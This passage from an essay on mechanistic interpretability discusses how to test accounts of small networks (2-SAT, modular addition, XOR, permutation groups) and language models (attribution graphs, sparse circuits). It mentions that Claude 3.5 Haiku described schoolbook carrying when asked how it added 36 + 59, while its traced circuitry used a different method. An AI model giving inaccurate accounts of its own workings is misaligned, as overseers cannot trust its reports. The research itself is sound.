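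The test of the parsing step depends heavily on what counts as the same parse. When the account ignores the order of the two literals, so that "*p* or *q*" and "*q* or *p*" are the same clause, the error bound is 0.0000374, or fewer than one formula in 26,000. The bound rises to 0.849 when the order must also match. The order doesn't affect whether a clause is true, so a network can solve the task without tracking it. An account that requires the order to match is therefore wrong about this network, even though it describes the input correctly.

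### Two readings of the same 34 neurons

Palumbo and colleagues gave the neurons two sets of labels. In the simpler reading, each neuron has a list of assignments and should be active iff the formula is true under at least one of them. In the other, each neuron has a decision tree whose questions concern whether the formula is true under particular assignments. A tree can express conditions that a list can't, such as "active if the formula is true under TTFFT, unless it is also true under FFFTT". (The five letters give the values of the five variables in order.)

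| Reading of the neurons | Error bound on internal states | Error bound on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 0.309 | 0.0029 |
| Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |

The trees describe the neurons better, but the lists are more than four times as good at predicting the network's outputs. A researcher who chose the account that best describes the neurons would therefore pick the one that predicts the outputs less well.

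Part of the explanation is that several neurons can respond to the same assignment. Suppose one neuron's list contains TTTTT and TTTTF, another's contains TTTTF and FFFFF, and a formula is true only under TTTTF. According to the labels, both neurons should be active. If only the second one is, the account gets the internal state wrong but still matches the network's output, "satisfiable". This case fails P2, which requires all 34 neurons to match. If errors were independent across neurons, a bound of 0.309 would mean each label is wrong on only about 1.1% of formulas, and a bound of 0.182 would mean about 0.6%.

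The lists also have the advantage, which has little to do with neurons, that together they contain all 32 assignments. A formula is satisfiable iff at least one of the 32 makes it true, so the lists lead to "satisfiable" for exactly the satisfiable formulas. Despite their detail, they give the same outputs as the one-line account that the network outputs "satisfiable" iff the formula is satisfiable. This account is the correctness condition, and it can fail only where the network makes a mistake, which happens on 0.24% of formulas, just under the bound of 0.29%.

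None of the trees includes truth under TFTFF or TTTFT as a reason for a neuron to be active, so the account should give "unsatisfiable" for a formula whose only solution is one of these. If one formula in six had exactly one solution, and that solution were equally likely to be any of the 32 assignments, this would happen for 1/6 × 2/32, or about 1%, of formulas. That would be enough to explain the difference between 0.0128 and 0.0029, though the true share of such formulas may differ.

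The trees' wrong answers mostly don't show where the network itself goes wrong. There are only two possible outputs, so whenever the account and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The network is wrong on 0.24% of formulas, so if the account disagrees with it on about 1.28%, the network is right in at least four out of five of those cases. The network must handle these formulas in a way that the trees don't capture.

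The one-line account predicts outputs as accurately as the lists and is far shorter, but the trees are better at predicting which neurons will be active. Neither reading gives both an accurate description of the neurons and a derivation of when the network fails.

### What the labels contribute

The outputs provide almost no evidence for any single neuron's label, even though they follow from the lists, which look like a complete set of labels for the 34 neurons. Swapping two neurons' lists would not change the account's output for any formula, because the output depends only on whether at least one neuron is active. Removing an assignment from one list would not change the output either, if another list also contains it. Researchers have to examine a neuron itself to find out whether its list is right.

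P2 can distinguish an account with the right lists from one that swaps them, whereas Davidson's interpreter had no such further evidence about words. But for deriving outputs, the labels add nothing to the sentence "some assignment makes every clause true".

Choosing the most accurate label for each neuron separately can also produce a less accurate account of the whole network. The trees match the neurons' behaviour more closely but produce worse outputs, because their remaining errors affect formulas for which no other neuron compensates.

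### Adding modulo 113 again

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the account of Nanda and colleagues' network, which turns numbers into points on circles and combines them. The intermediate results are coordinates, such as 0.5493. No network will match an account to every decimal place, so the researchers had to decide which coordinates count as the same. The account and the network agreed almost perfectly under one way of grouping the internal states, but the agreement failed completely when the researchers rounded to one decimal place instead.

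Rounding can do this to a good account. N2 gives an input ten coordinates, two for each of the five frequencies. Rounding to one decimal place divides the numbers into intervals 0.1 wide, so if each of the network's coordinates is off by 0.02, each has about a one in five chance of landing in the wrong interval. All ten land in the right interval only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. With errors of 0.05, the figure is 0.1%.

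Yet errors of that size would not change the network's answers. When all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores at least 2.4 more than any other. Two possible answers differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, so moving each of the ten coordinates by up to 0.05 changes the gap between their scores by at most 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1. This is less than 2.4, so the right answer still scores highest. An account could therefore fail P2 on nearly every input and still pass P4 on all of them.

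A looser grouping would assign each set of ten coordinates to whichever of the 113 remainders fits it best. The coordinates for different remainders are at least 2.2 apart in ten-dimensional space, so the match would still be correct with a combined error of up to 1.1. But the test would then show only that the state determines the remainder, which might also be true of a network that had memorised every answer. It would no longer test the account's claims about circles and frequencies. If the grouping put all states together, every account would agree with every network.

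So a statement such as "the account agrees with the network on 99% of inputs" is incomplete without the grouping. Researchers need to choose the grouping, like the account's domain and language, before they see the results.

A match is also weaker evidence when the maps can be chosen freely, because a complicated α can itself perform the computation credited to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps could achieve near-perfect alignment between an algorithm and a network, even when the network could not do the task. Palumbo and colleagues used learned linear maps for the addition network, which reduces this risk because linear maps can compute far less on their own. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one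 of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

### Five variables and six

The axioms hold for a distribution of inputs, which for the 2-SAT network is formulas with ten clauses and five variables. The tests therefore don't cover formulas with six variables. None of the labels would apply to those formulas, which have 64 possible assignments, because an assignment such as TFTFF has no value for the sixth variable. Nothing in the evidence supports extending the one-line account to six variables either, although it would still make sense there, since it refers only to formulas and assignments. The network tries 32 assignments, and this method would not extend to 64 without more neurons or training. If the network had instead followed chains of implications, there would be some reason to expect the same steps to work with one more variable.

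Researchers can make a stronger claim about a network they build by hand. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs a transformer that writes out its search for an assignment that satisfies a formula. The transformer guesses the value of a variable, derives what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, as in the standard DPLL procedure. The paper proves that the transformer follows this procedure step by step on every formula up to a fixed number of variables and clauses, so the claim requires no sampling and ε is zero.

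Even this account leaves out how the network chooses which literal to guess next. DPLL needs a rule for that choice, and the proof defines the rule as whatever the transformer chooses. A reader can therefore derive that the search is valid, but not which guess comes next. The account is also limited by formula size. The construction takes the numbers of variables and clauses as parameters, so it can produce a network for six variables as well as for five, but a proof about the five-variable network does not cover formulas with six.

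## Choosing between accounts that fit equally well

When two accounts pass every available test, researchers can look for a new test or conclude that the accounts differ only in wording. Davidson concluded that theories that disagree over what names refer to differ only in wording, because he thought no possible evidence could favor one over another.

### A twisted theory of "Asa runs"

Suppose that Beth is Asa's best friend. Williams replaces the first two axioms of the toy language with these:

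- A1*. "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend.
- A2*. A name followed by "runs" is a true sentence iff the thing that the name refers to is the best friend of someone who runs.

"Asa" refers to Beth under A1*, so under A2* "Asa runs" is true iff Beth is the best friend of someone who runs. If Beth is the best friend of Asa and no one else, the changes to the two axioms cancel out, and the sentence is true iff Asa runs.

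If Beth were also Carl's best friend, the sentence would wrongly be true when only Carl was running. The general version of the argument avoids this problem by using a permutation *f*, which sends each thing to exactly one thing and never sends two things to the same one. Every name now refers to whatever *f* sends its usual bearer to, and "runs" is true of a thing iff whatever *f* sends to that thing runs. Let *f* send Asa to Beth, Beth to Carl and Carl to Asa. "Asa" then refers to Beth, and only Asa is sent to Beth, so "Asa runs" is true iff Asa runs. The axioms for "Not:" and "and" don't mention reference, so they can stay as they are.

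Since *f* can be any permutation, "Asa" could refer to anything, including the Titanic. Davidson accepted this and concluded that there is no fact about what a name refers to.

If we follow the grammar of the sentence step by step, the twisted theory gives "'Asa runs' is true iff the thing that *f* sends to *f*(Asa) runs", and it takes a further inference to reach "iff Asa runs". We could require a theory to produce the plain statement without that inference, but as Williams points out, this only moves the choice to an earlier stage. The interpreter first has to get the plain statement from observations of speakers, who hold "Asa runs" true exactly when Asa runs. That is also exactly when the thing that *f* sends to *f*(Asa) runs, so the observations fit both statements equally well.

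Davidson's requirement that an account be lawlike rules out some of the twisted ones. If Asa ran but Beth had never existed, the plain condition would hold and the twisted one would fail. But this objection would not apply to a permutation that exchanges people with numbers, if numbers exist in every possible situation.

The twisted axioms are longer than the originals only if the interpreter's language lacks certain words, so their length is a weak reason to reject them as less simple. Suppose the language has a name "Fasa" for *f*(Asa) and a verb "fruns" that applies to whatever *f* pairs with a runner. The twisted axioms then say that "Asa" refers to Fasa, and that a name followed by "runs" is true iff its bearer fruns, which makes them as short as the originals. Description length has the same weakness, since it depends on which words are basic. David Lewis proposed measuring simplicity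 in a privileged language whose basic predicates stand for fundamental properties, but a follower of Davidson may not want to accept this.

Williams also considers counting a claim as true only if it holds on every adequate theory. All the theories agree that "Asa runs" is true iff Asa runs, but they disagree about what "Asa" refers to, so only the claim about the sentence counts as true. One has to compare whole theories, because combining A1* with the ordinary axiom for "runs" would make the sentence true iff Beth runs. Davidson preferred to say that the theories describe different languages, but Williams doubts that anything could then make a person a speaker of one of those languages rather than another.

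### Which number "50" stands for

A similar argument works for the network that adds modulo 113, even if we know everything about its activations. In N1, the token "50" stands for the number 50. Suppose each token instead stands for seven times its usual number, modulo 113. Then "100" stands for 22, "50" for 11 and "37" for 33. The network still adds, because it outputs "37" when given "100" and "50", and 22 + 11 = 33. The same holds for every pair, since 7*a* + 7*b* = 7(*a* + *b*).

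To compensate, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in N1 become 2, 5, 22, 6 and 72. At frequency 2, the number 22 lies at 44/113 of a turn, the same position as the number 100 at frequency 14. All the other coordinates also stay the same. Both accounts give the same outputs, scores and intervention effects in every case, so no experiment on the network could show whether "50" stands for 50 or for 11. The only reason to prefer 50 is that the people who use the network write "50" for fifty.

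The Davidsonian reply is that only what the accounts share is fact, and that seems right here. The accounts have the same coordinates and outputs, and differ only in how they number the tokens. Even the claim that the network uses frequency 14 depends on that numbering.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

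They first found every circuit that computes XOR perfectly on its own, then every way of assigning logical operations such as "and" and "or" to each circuit's neurons that fits their activations. They also searched in the other direction, starting with logical formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that pass every interchange intervention for a formula's intermediate steps.

| | Main example | Another network of the same size |
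|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of these circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Average per circuit | 535.8 | 1,936 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that fit | 2 | 4 |

The two formulas for the main example fit the network in 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

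Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some explanations that are incompatible in this sense are both true. For example, if a network does the same work twice, two circuits can each be enough to compute XOR. Other disagreements come from sorting a neuron's activations into only two categories. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, the first neuron's activations fall into three separate ranges, depending on whether both inputs are 0, both are 1, or they differ. If we group the middle range with the "both 0" range, the neuron computes "not both are 1". If we group it with the "both 1" range, the neuron computes "neither is 1". Both labels are correct, but each merges two ranges that the neuron keeps separate.

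Two further interpretations of that circuit do contradict each other. They agree about the first four neurons but differ about the last. In the table, *U* and *V* are the first-layer neurons, and *P* and *Q* are the second-layer neurons.

| Inputs | *U*: not both are 1 | *V*: neither is 1 | *P*: if *U* then *V* | *Q*: *U* or *V* | "not *P*" | "*Q* and not *P*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
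| Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give rival descriptions of the output neuron. They would disagree only if *P* and *Q* were both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. But a researcher can run the network on the input (1, 1), where *Q* is 0, and replace *P*'s activation with its activation on (0, 1). The output should then be 1 if the neuron computes "not *P*", and 0 if it computes "*Q* and not *P*". At most one of the descriptions can be right about the output after this swap.

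Here the rivals disagree about something a researcher can find out, so it would be a mistake to treat only what they share as fact. The same is true of rivals that give different outputs on new inputs, like the two rules for closing brackets. The Davidsonian reply works only once no further evidence could separate the accounts. All the interpretations of the XOR network give the same four outputs, so someone who wants to know only the output for each pair of inputs can accept the reply early. Much more evidence is needed before it applies for someone who plans to edit the network.

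Méloux and colleagues compare such accounts to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same observations. The comparison suits the two readings of "50" better than the two descriptions of the output neuron. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can settle the choice, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. Interventions did not rule out all the competing accounts, because all 159 fits passed every swap for their formula's steps.

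### Alignment maps that fit anything

Those searches aligned each step of a formula with a group of whole neurons. Researchers often use more flexible alignments, in which a map first re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates and a step then corresponds to some of those coordinates. The map has to be reversible, so that researchers can change a coordinate and translate the result back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

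1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of all finite texts.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is the most surprising, but the paper shows that it almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if we ignore the limited precision of computers.

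Here is roughly why such a map exists. Because the activations still determine the input, a complicated map can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's intermediate variable, and store its value in one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between two inputs usually gives a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The map can be designed to translate that combination into any unused activations, including ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, which exist by the third assumption. The network then matches the algorithm because of how the map was designed, not because of the steps the network performs.

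A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training would find one, so the paper trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. For the algorithm that first compares the items within each pair, linear maps fitted the trained network much less well in its third layer, while non-linear maps fitted nearly perfectly in all three layers. Non-linear maps even reached over 80% accuracy on swaps in a network with random weights. But in practice the maps did not fit every algorithm. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, and the paper suggests that its maps were too small for this algorithm.

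The other task used Pythia, a family of language models. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the text "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps fitted it perfectly to models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted nearly perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

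*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this theorem as a stronger version of the old philosophical worry that any system implements any computation under a suitable translation. It also notes that the theorem resembles triviality arguments about compositionality. Zadrozny's encoding relies on the freedom to choose any function as a word's meaning, and the theorem relies on the same freedom in choosing a map.

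Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Linear maps can also find spurious variables. A stricter class of maps would not settle every case either, since a failed search may only mean that the map was too simple. When simple maps fail, *Parasite Features* recommends trying more expressive ones on demanding tasks, where spurious matches are harder to find.

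Researchers faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on a solution. They have tried limiting how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and measuring a probe's description length. For accounts of networks, I think the length of the account should include the map, since a map that calculates the algorithm's variables is part of the explanation. Testing the map on new inputs is easier than measuring its length and does not depend on a choice of encoding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested maps on sentences with names that had not occurred in training, and accuracy on swaps was low.

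Even a perfect match under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that determining this takes a further requirement, which gives each variable its own block of the network. The uncertainty about location does not matter for an account that makes no claims about it.

### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

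Researchers published two explanations of the same kind of network in 2023 and 2024. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Like the numbers modulo 113, the rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the network instead works by elimination. In their account, each neuron concerns a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth position. If the right answer is outside the set, the neuron raises the scores of all the rearrangements outside it. Together, the neurons give the right answer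 the highest score.

Both explanations relied on real properties of the neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both properties in every network they examined. But neither explanation specified how the neurons combine. The first treated the multiplication as a black box, and the second allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

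Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors inside the network. In the simplest case there are five vectors, one for each object, and the circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Their formula for this case reduces to a short rule. For the inputs *x* and *y* and a possible answer *z*, let *g* be the rearrangement that remains when we undo *x* and *y* in *z*. It leaves everything in place iff *z* is the right answer. The circuit gives each position *j* a number α*ⱼ*, and

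score of *z* = constant − Σ*ⱼ* [α*g*₍*ⱼ*₎ − α*ⱼ*]₊

where *g*(*j*) is the position to which *g* moves the object at *j*, and [ ]₊ again replaces negative values with zero. A possible answer therefore loses points whenever *g* moves an object to a position with a higher number. If the five numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an answer for which *g* exchanges the first two objects loses one point. One for which *g* moves every object one place along, and the last object to the front, loses four. The right answer loses none, and every other answer loses something as long as the five numbers differ.

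The score depends only on *g*, so if this idealised circuit is right for one pair of inputs, it is right for every pair. Wu and colleagues used this to write a compact proof, which checks the idealised circuit once and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. They tried it on 100 trained networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
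| Explanation with sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Explanation by elimination | 0% | Not reported |

Few networks had a guarantee near the average of 50.4%. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the failures turned out to be networks that did not fit the explanation, because some pairs of vectors had no neuron or because the numbers α differed between neurons. Among the 55% of networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

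Interventions had not settled the dispute. The results of Stander and colleagues' experiments agreed with their explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network to which that explanation could not apply. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than such results are, because a badly mistaken explanation cannot produce one. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to turn Stander and colleagues' informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they grant that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

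The new explanation also solved a puzzle in the 2023 results, where networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs at least five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

This outcome counts against applying the Davidsonian reply too quickly, because combining the observations behind the two explanations taught researchers more than keeping only what the explanations shared would have. In 2023 and 2024, they shared little more than the claim that the networks combine rearrangements. Yet the properties of individual neurons that each explanation relied on were compatible, and Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they come from a set of vectors of the right kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later used the dispute to motivate their list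 of explanatory virtues, and they consider compact proofs promising because these take many of those virtues into account. About half of the networks still lack a full explanation of this kind.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without stating it

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, proposes a way to compare networks without first choosing an account of either. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent iff every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample:

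1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. For each original network, check whether its own variant is at least as similar to it as the other original is.
4. Repeat with new variants. If a network's own variants are closer only about half the time, the two networks are hard to tell apart.

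The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if a network's own variants are closer to it in half of the comparisons and 0 if they are closer in all of them. If they were closer in 150 of 200 comparisons, the score would be 0.5. The score can mislead because it is also 1 when one network is always closer to its own variants and the other never is.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the four sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.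 The method therefore detected both the exact algorithm and the broader family.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Earlier research had found that the two GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the result is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

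The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from the 600 small networks. Models in one family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also depends on earlier interpretability work, even though it avoids stating the algorithm, because Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each model lie outside the circuit before they could make the variants. That earlier work may have found only one of several valid circuits.

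Whether two networks count as equivalent also depends on how detailed an interpretation has to be. No linear map can turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another across all 113 numbers, so congruity would probably be low for two of Nanda and colleagues' addition networks that share no frequencies. That low score would be correct if an interpretation had to be as detailed as N1, but wrong if the one-line account were enough.

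## Applying the standards to language models

The earlier research on GPT-2 and Pythia explained how the models handle one kind of sentence. Addition is a better starting point for asking how much of a language model's behaviour has an account, because each problem has exactly one correct answer and, once we limit the size of the numbers, there are finitely many problems.

### Adding with many partial rules

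An account of addition in a small network can be nearly complete. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which variables could stand for some of the numbers. The researchers ran the adding part alone on every pair of numbers, and it gave the right answer for 99.94% of them.

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, and they seem to do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues found that several of them use a "bag of heuristics", a small set of neurons that each implement a rule of thumb, rather than a step-by-step algorithm or memorised answers. For 36 + 59, one neuron might be active because the answer lies between 88 and 97, and raise the score of every number in that range. Another might be active because the last digits are 6 and 9, and raise the score of every number ending in 5. Neither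 neuron determines the answer alone, but only 95 gets a higher score from both.

The stated algorithm is therefore a sum of votes. It covers short prompts with two numbers and an operator, where the heuristics explain most but not all of the models' accuracy. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which studies such neurons in sums written as symbols, text and code, leaves the attention heads and early layers intact when it scores a circuit. A high score then shows that the chosen neurons can finish the calculation from the inputs they receive, but it doesn't explain how the rest of the network computes those inputs.

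Carrying is another gap. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that the carry is essential to the usual addition algorithm, and questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful or only incidental to what the models do. It reports no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely on memory and heuristics, and suggests the answer is probably a mixture. The same question arises for comparing quantities, where *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models use heuristics.

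*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found more order in a Llama model. The researchers trained probes on ordinary addition to read the positions of numbers on circles, like those in N1. They then used the probes on cyclic tasks, such as finding the month six months after August. Changing the activations to match a different sum changed the model's answers on these tasks too. The model used circles suited to decimal numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than circles with a period of 12 to match the months. In the August example, it apparently adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then turns 14 into February.

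Those three periods explain only part of the computation. The numbers 14 and 4 differ by ten, so they have the same position on all three circles, and a model that used only those positions could not distinguish February (14) from April (4). The model must also have some information about the approximate size of the sum.

### One sum traced by an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a model reaches its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It has four steps:

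1. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It does the same work with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Extra nodes in the graph stand for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, and draw an arrow for each effect.
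4. They remove the weak arrows, group similar features, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

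The graph covers one prompt, so it is not yet an account. We can try to turn it into one for all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99:

- The last digit of the output is the last digit of the sum of the two final digits.
- The output is the number with that last digit that lies closest to the estimate.

The output is therefore right if the estimate is off by less than 5, and wrong by at least ten if it is off by more than 5. We still need to say how the model makes its estimate. Suppose it replaces each number by the middle of its group of ten, so that 36 becomes 34.5 and 59 becomes 54.5. The estimate is then 89, and the closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is wrong. This model would be wrong by ten on a fifth of all sums and would have a tie between two answers on another tenth. If it replaced only the second number, the estimate would never be off by more than 4.5, and every answer would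 be right. Both versions have the same two paths but give different outputs for 2,000 sums, so a drawing of the paths doesn't show whether the output condition is met.

Parts of the graph seem to apply beyond this prompt. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of journal references, where the model had to predict a year from a volume number. Evans and Davies looked for this kind of shared cause in speakers.

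Coverage is much lower for behaviour in general. Ameisen and colleagues reported that the model with the transcoder in place gave the same output as the original in about half of cases, and Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Later work has made some progress, but its explanations of attention are rarely simple.

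It is also hard to combine many graphs into one account. The weights are the same for every prompt, but reading the connections between features directly from them can be misleading. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that large weights can join features that never interact on real text, because many features share the same limited space. These "interference weights" look like steps of the computation but are useless or even harmful to it, so researchers have to go prompt by prompt to get clean circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that a model's own neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. That may make a trained stand-in unnecessary, but researchers would still have to state what holds across prompts.

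### Whether a bag of rules is a table

A list of several thousand rules of thumb and a table of answers are both finite. A rule like "if the final digits are 6 and 9, favour answers ending in 5" is more systematic than a row of the table, because it applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums and makes the same contribution to each. It also predicts outputs for sums that were not used to find it.

Whether the whole list of rules is shorter than a table depends on the domain. Suppose a model uses 3,000 rules, and each takes 60 bits to write down, including its range and strength. The list takes 180,000 bits. A table of all the sums of numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, which is shorter. If the same rules also cover numbers up to 999, the table grows to about 11 million bits, and the list takes less than 2% of that. If the model needs new rules for each new range of numbers, the list grows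 too, and its advantage shrinks or disappears.

The rule "it outputs the sum" is shorter than either, and for a model that rarely makes mistakes it predicts the outputs about as well. The bag's extra length is justified only if a reader can learn something more from it, such as which sums the model gets wrong. For that, it must include how strongly each neuron favours its answers, because when several rules disagree, a list of which answers each neuron favours is not enough to determine the model's output.

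A list may also be long only because it uses the wrong vocabulary. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 10 is most active at every tenth number, and a researcher who labels neurons one at a time could easily record it as a rule about last digits. A hundred such neurons would get a hundred labels, although one statement about circles might cover them all. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model's addition neurons are few and fall into groups by period, which lends some support to this idea. The networks that multiply modulo a prime also seemed to have no readable algorithm until researchers put the numbers in a different order.

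### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the network to make it easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

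For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on code in general.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The output condition is therefore that the network closes the string with a double mark iff a double mark opened it, which is also the correctness condition for this task.

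The circuit for closing lists of numbers is more revealing, because its output condition differs from the correctness condition. A flat list ends with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that the network does not count brackets exactly. An attention head takes the average of an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 0.05:

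| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Network closes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 30 | 0.033 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the full network. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. An account should be a short statement about the input from which a reader can derive both right and wrong outputs, including on inputs unlike the ones that led to it, and few findings about language models come closer to that.

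The success is still narrow. Gao and colleagues chose three of the tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day working through each circuit by hand. The parts in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out other parts with 1,217 more. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task.

At a fixed size, a sparser network predicts text less well. A larger network predicts better and has simpler circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, so they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model or to explain one fully.

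They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. These results are preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes extracting sparse circuits directly from dense models, which would remove the need to train a sparse one.

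### When a small circuit is the wrong one

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuits did not always do what the model did.

One task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the prompts used to find the circuit, one name was male and the other female. Two rules fit these prompts perfectly:

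- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
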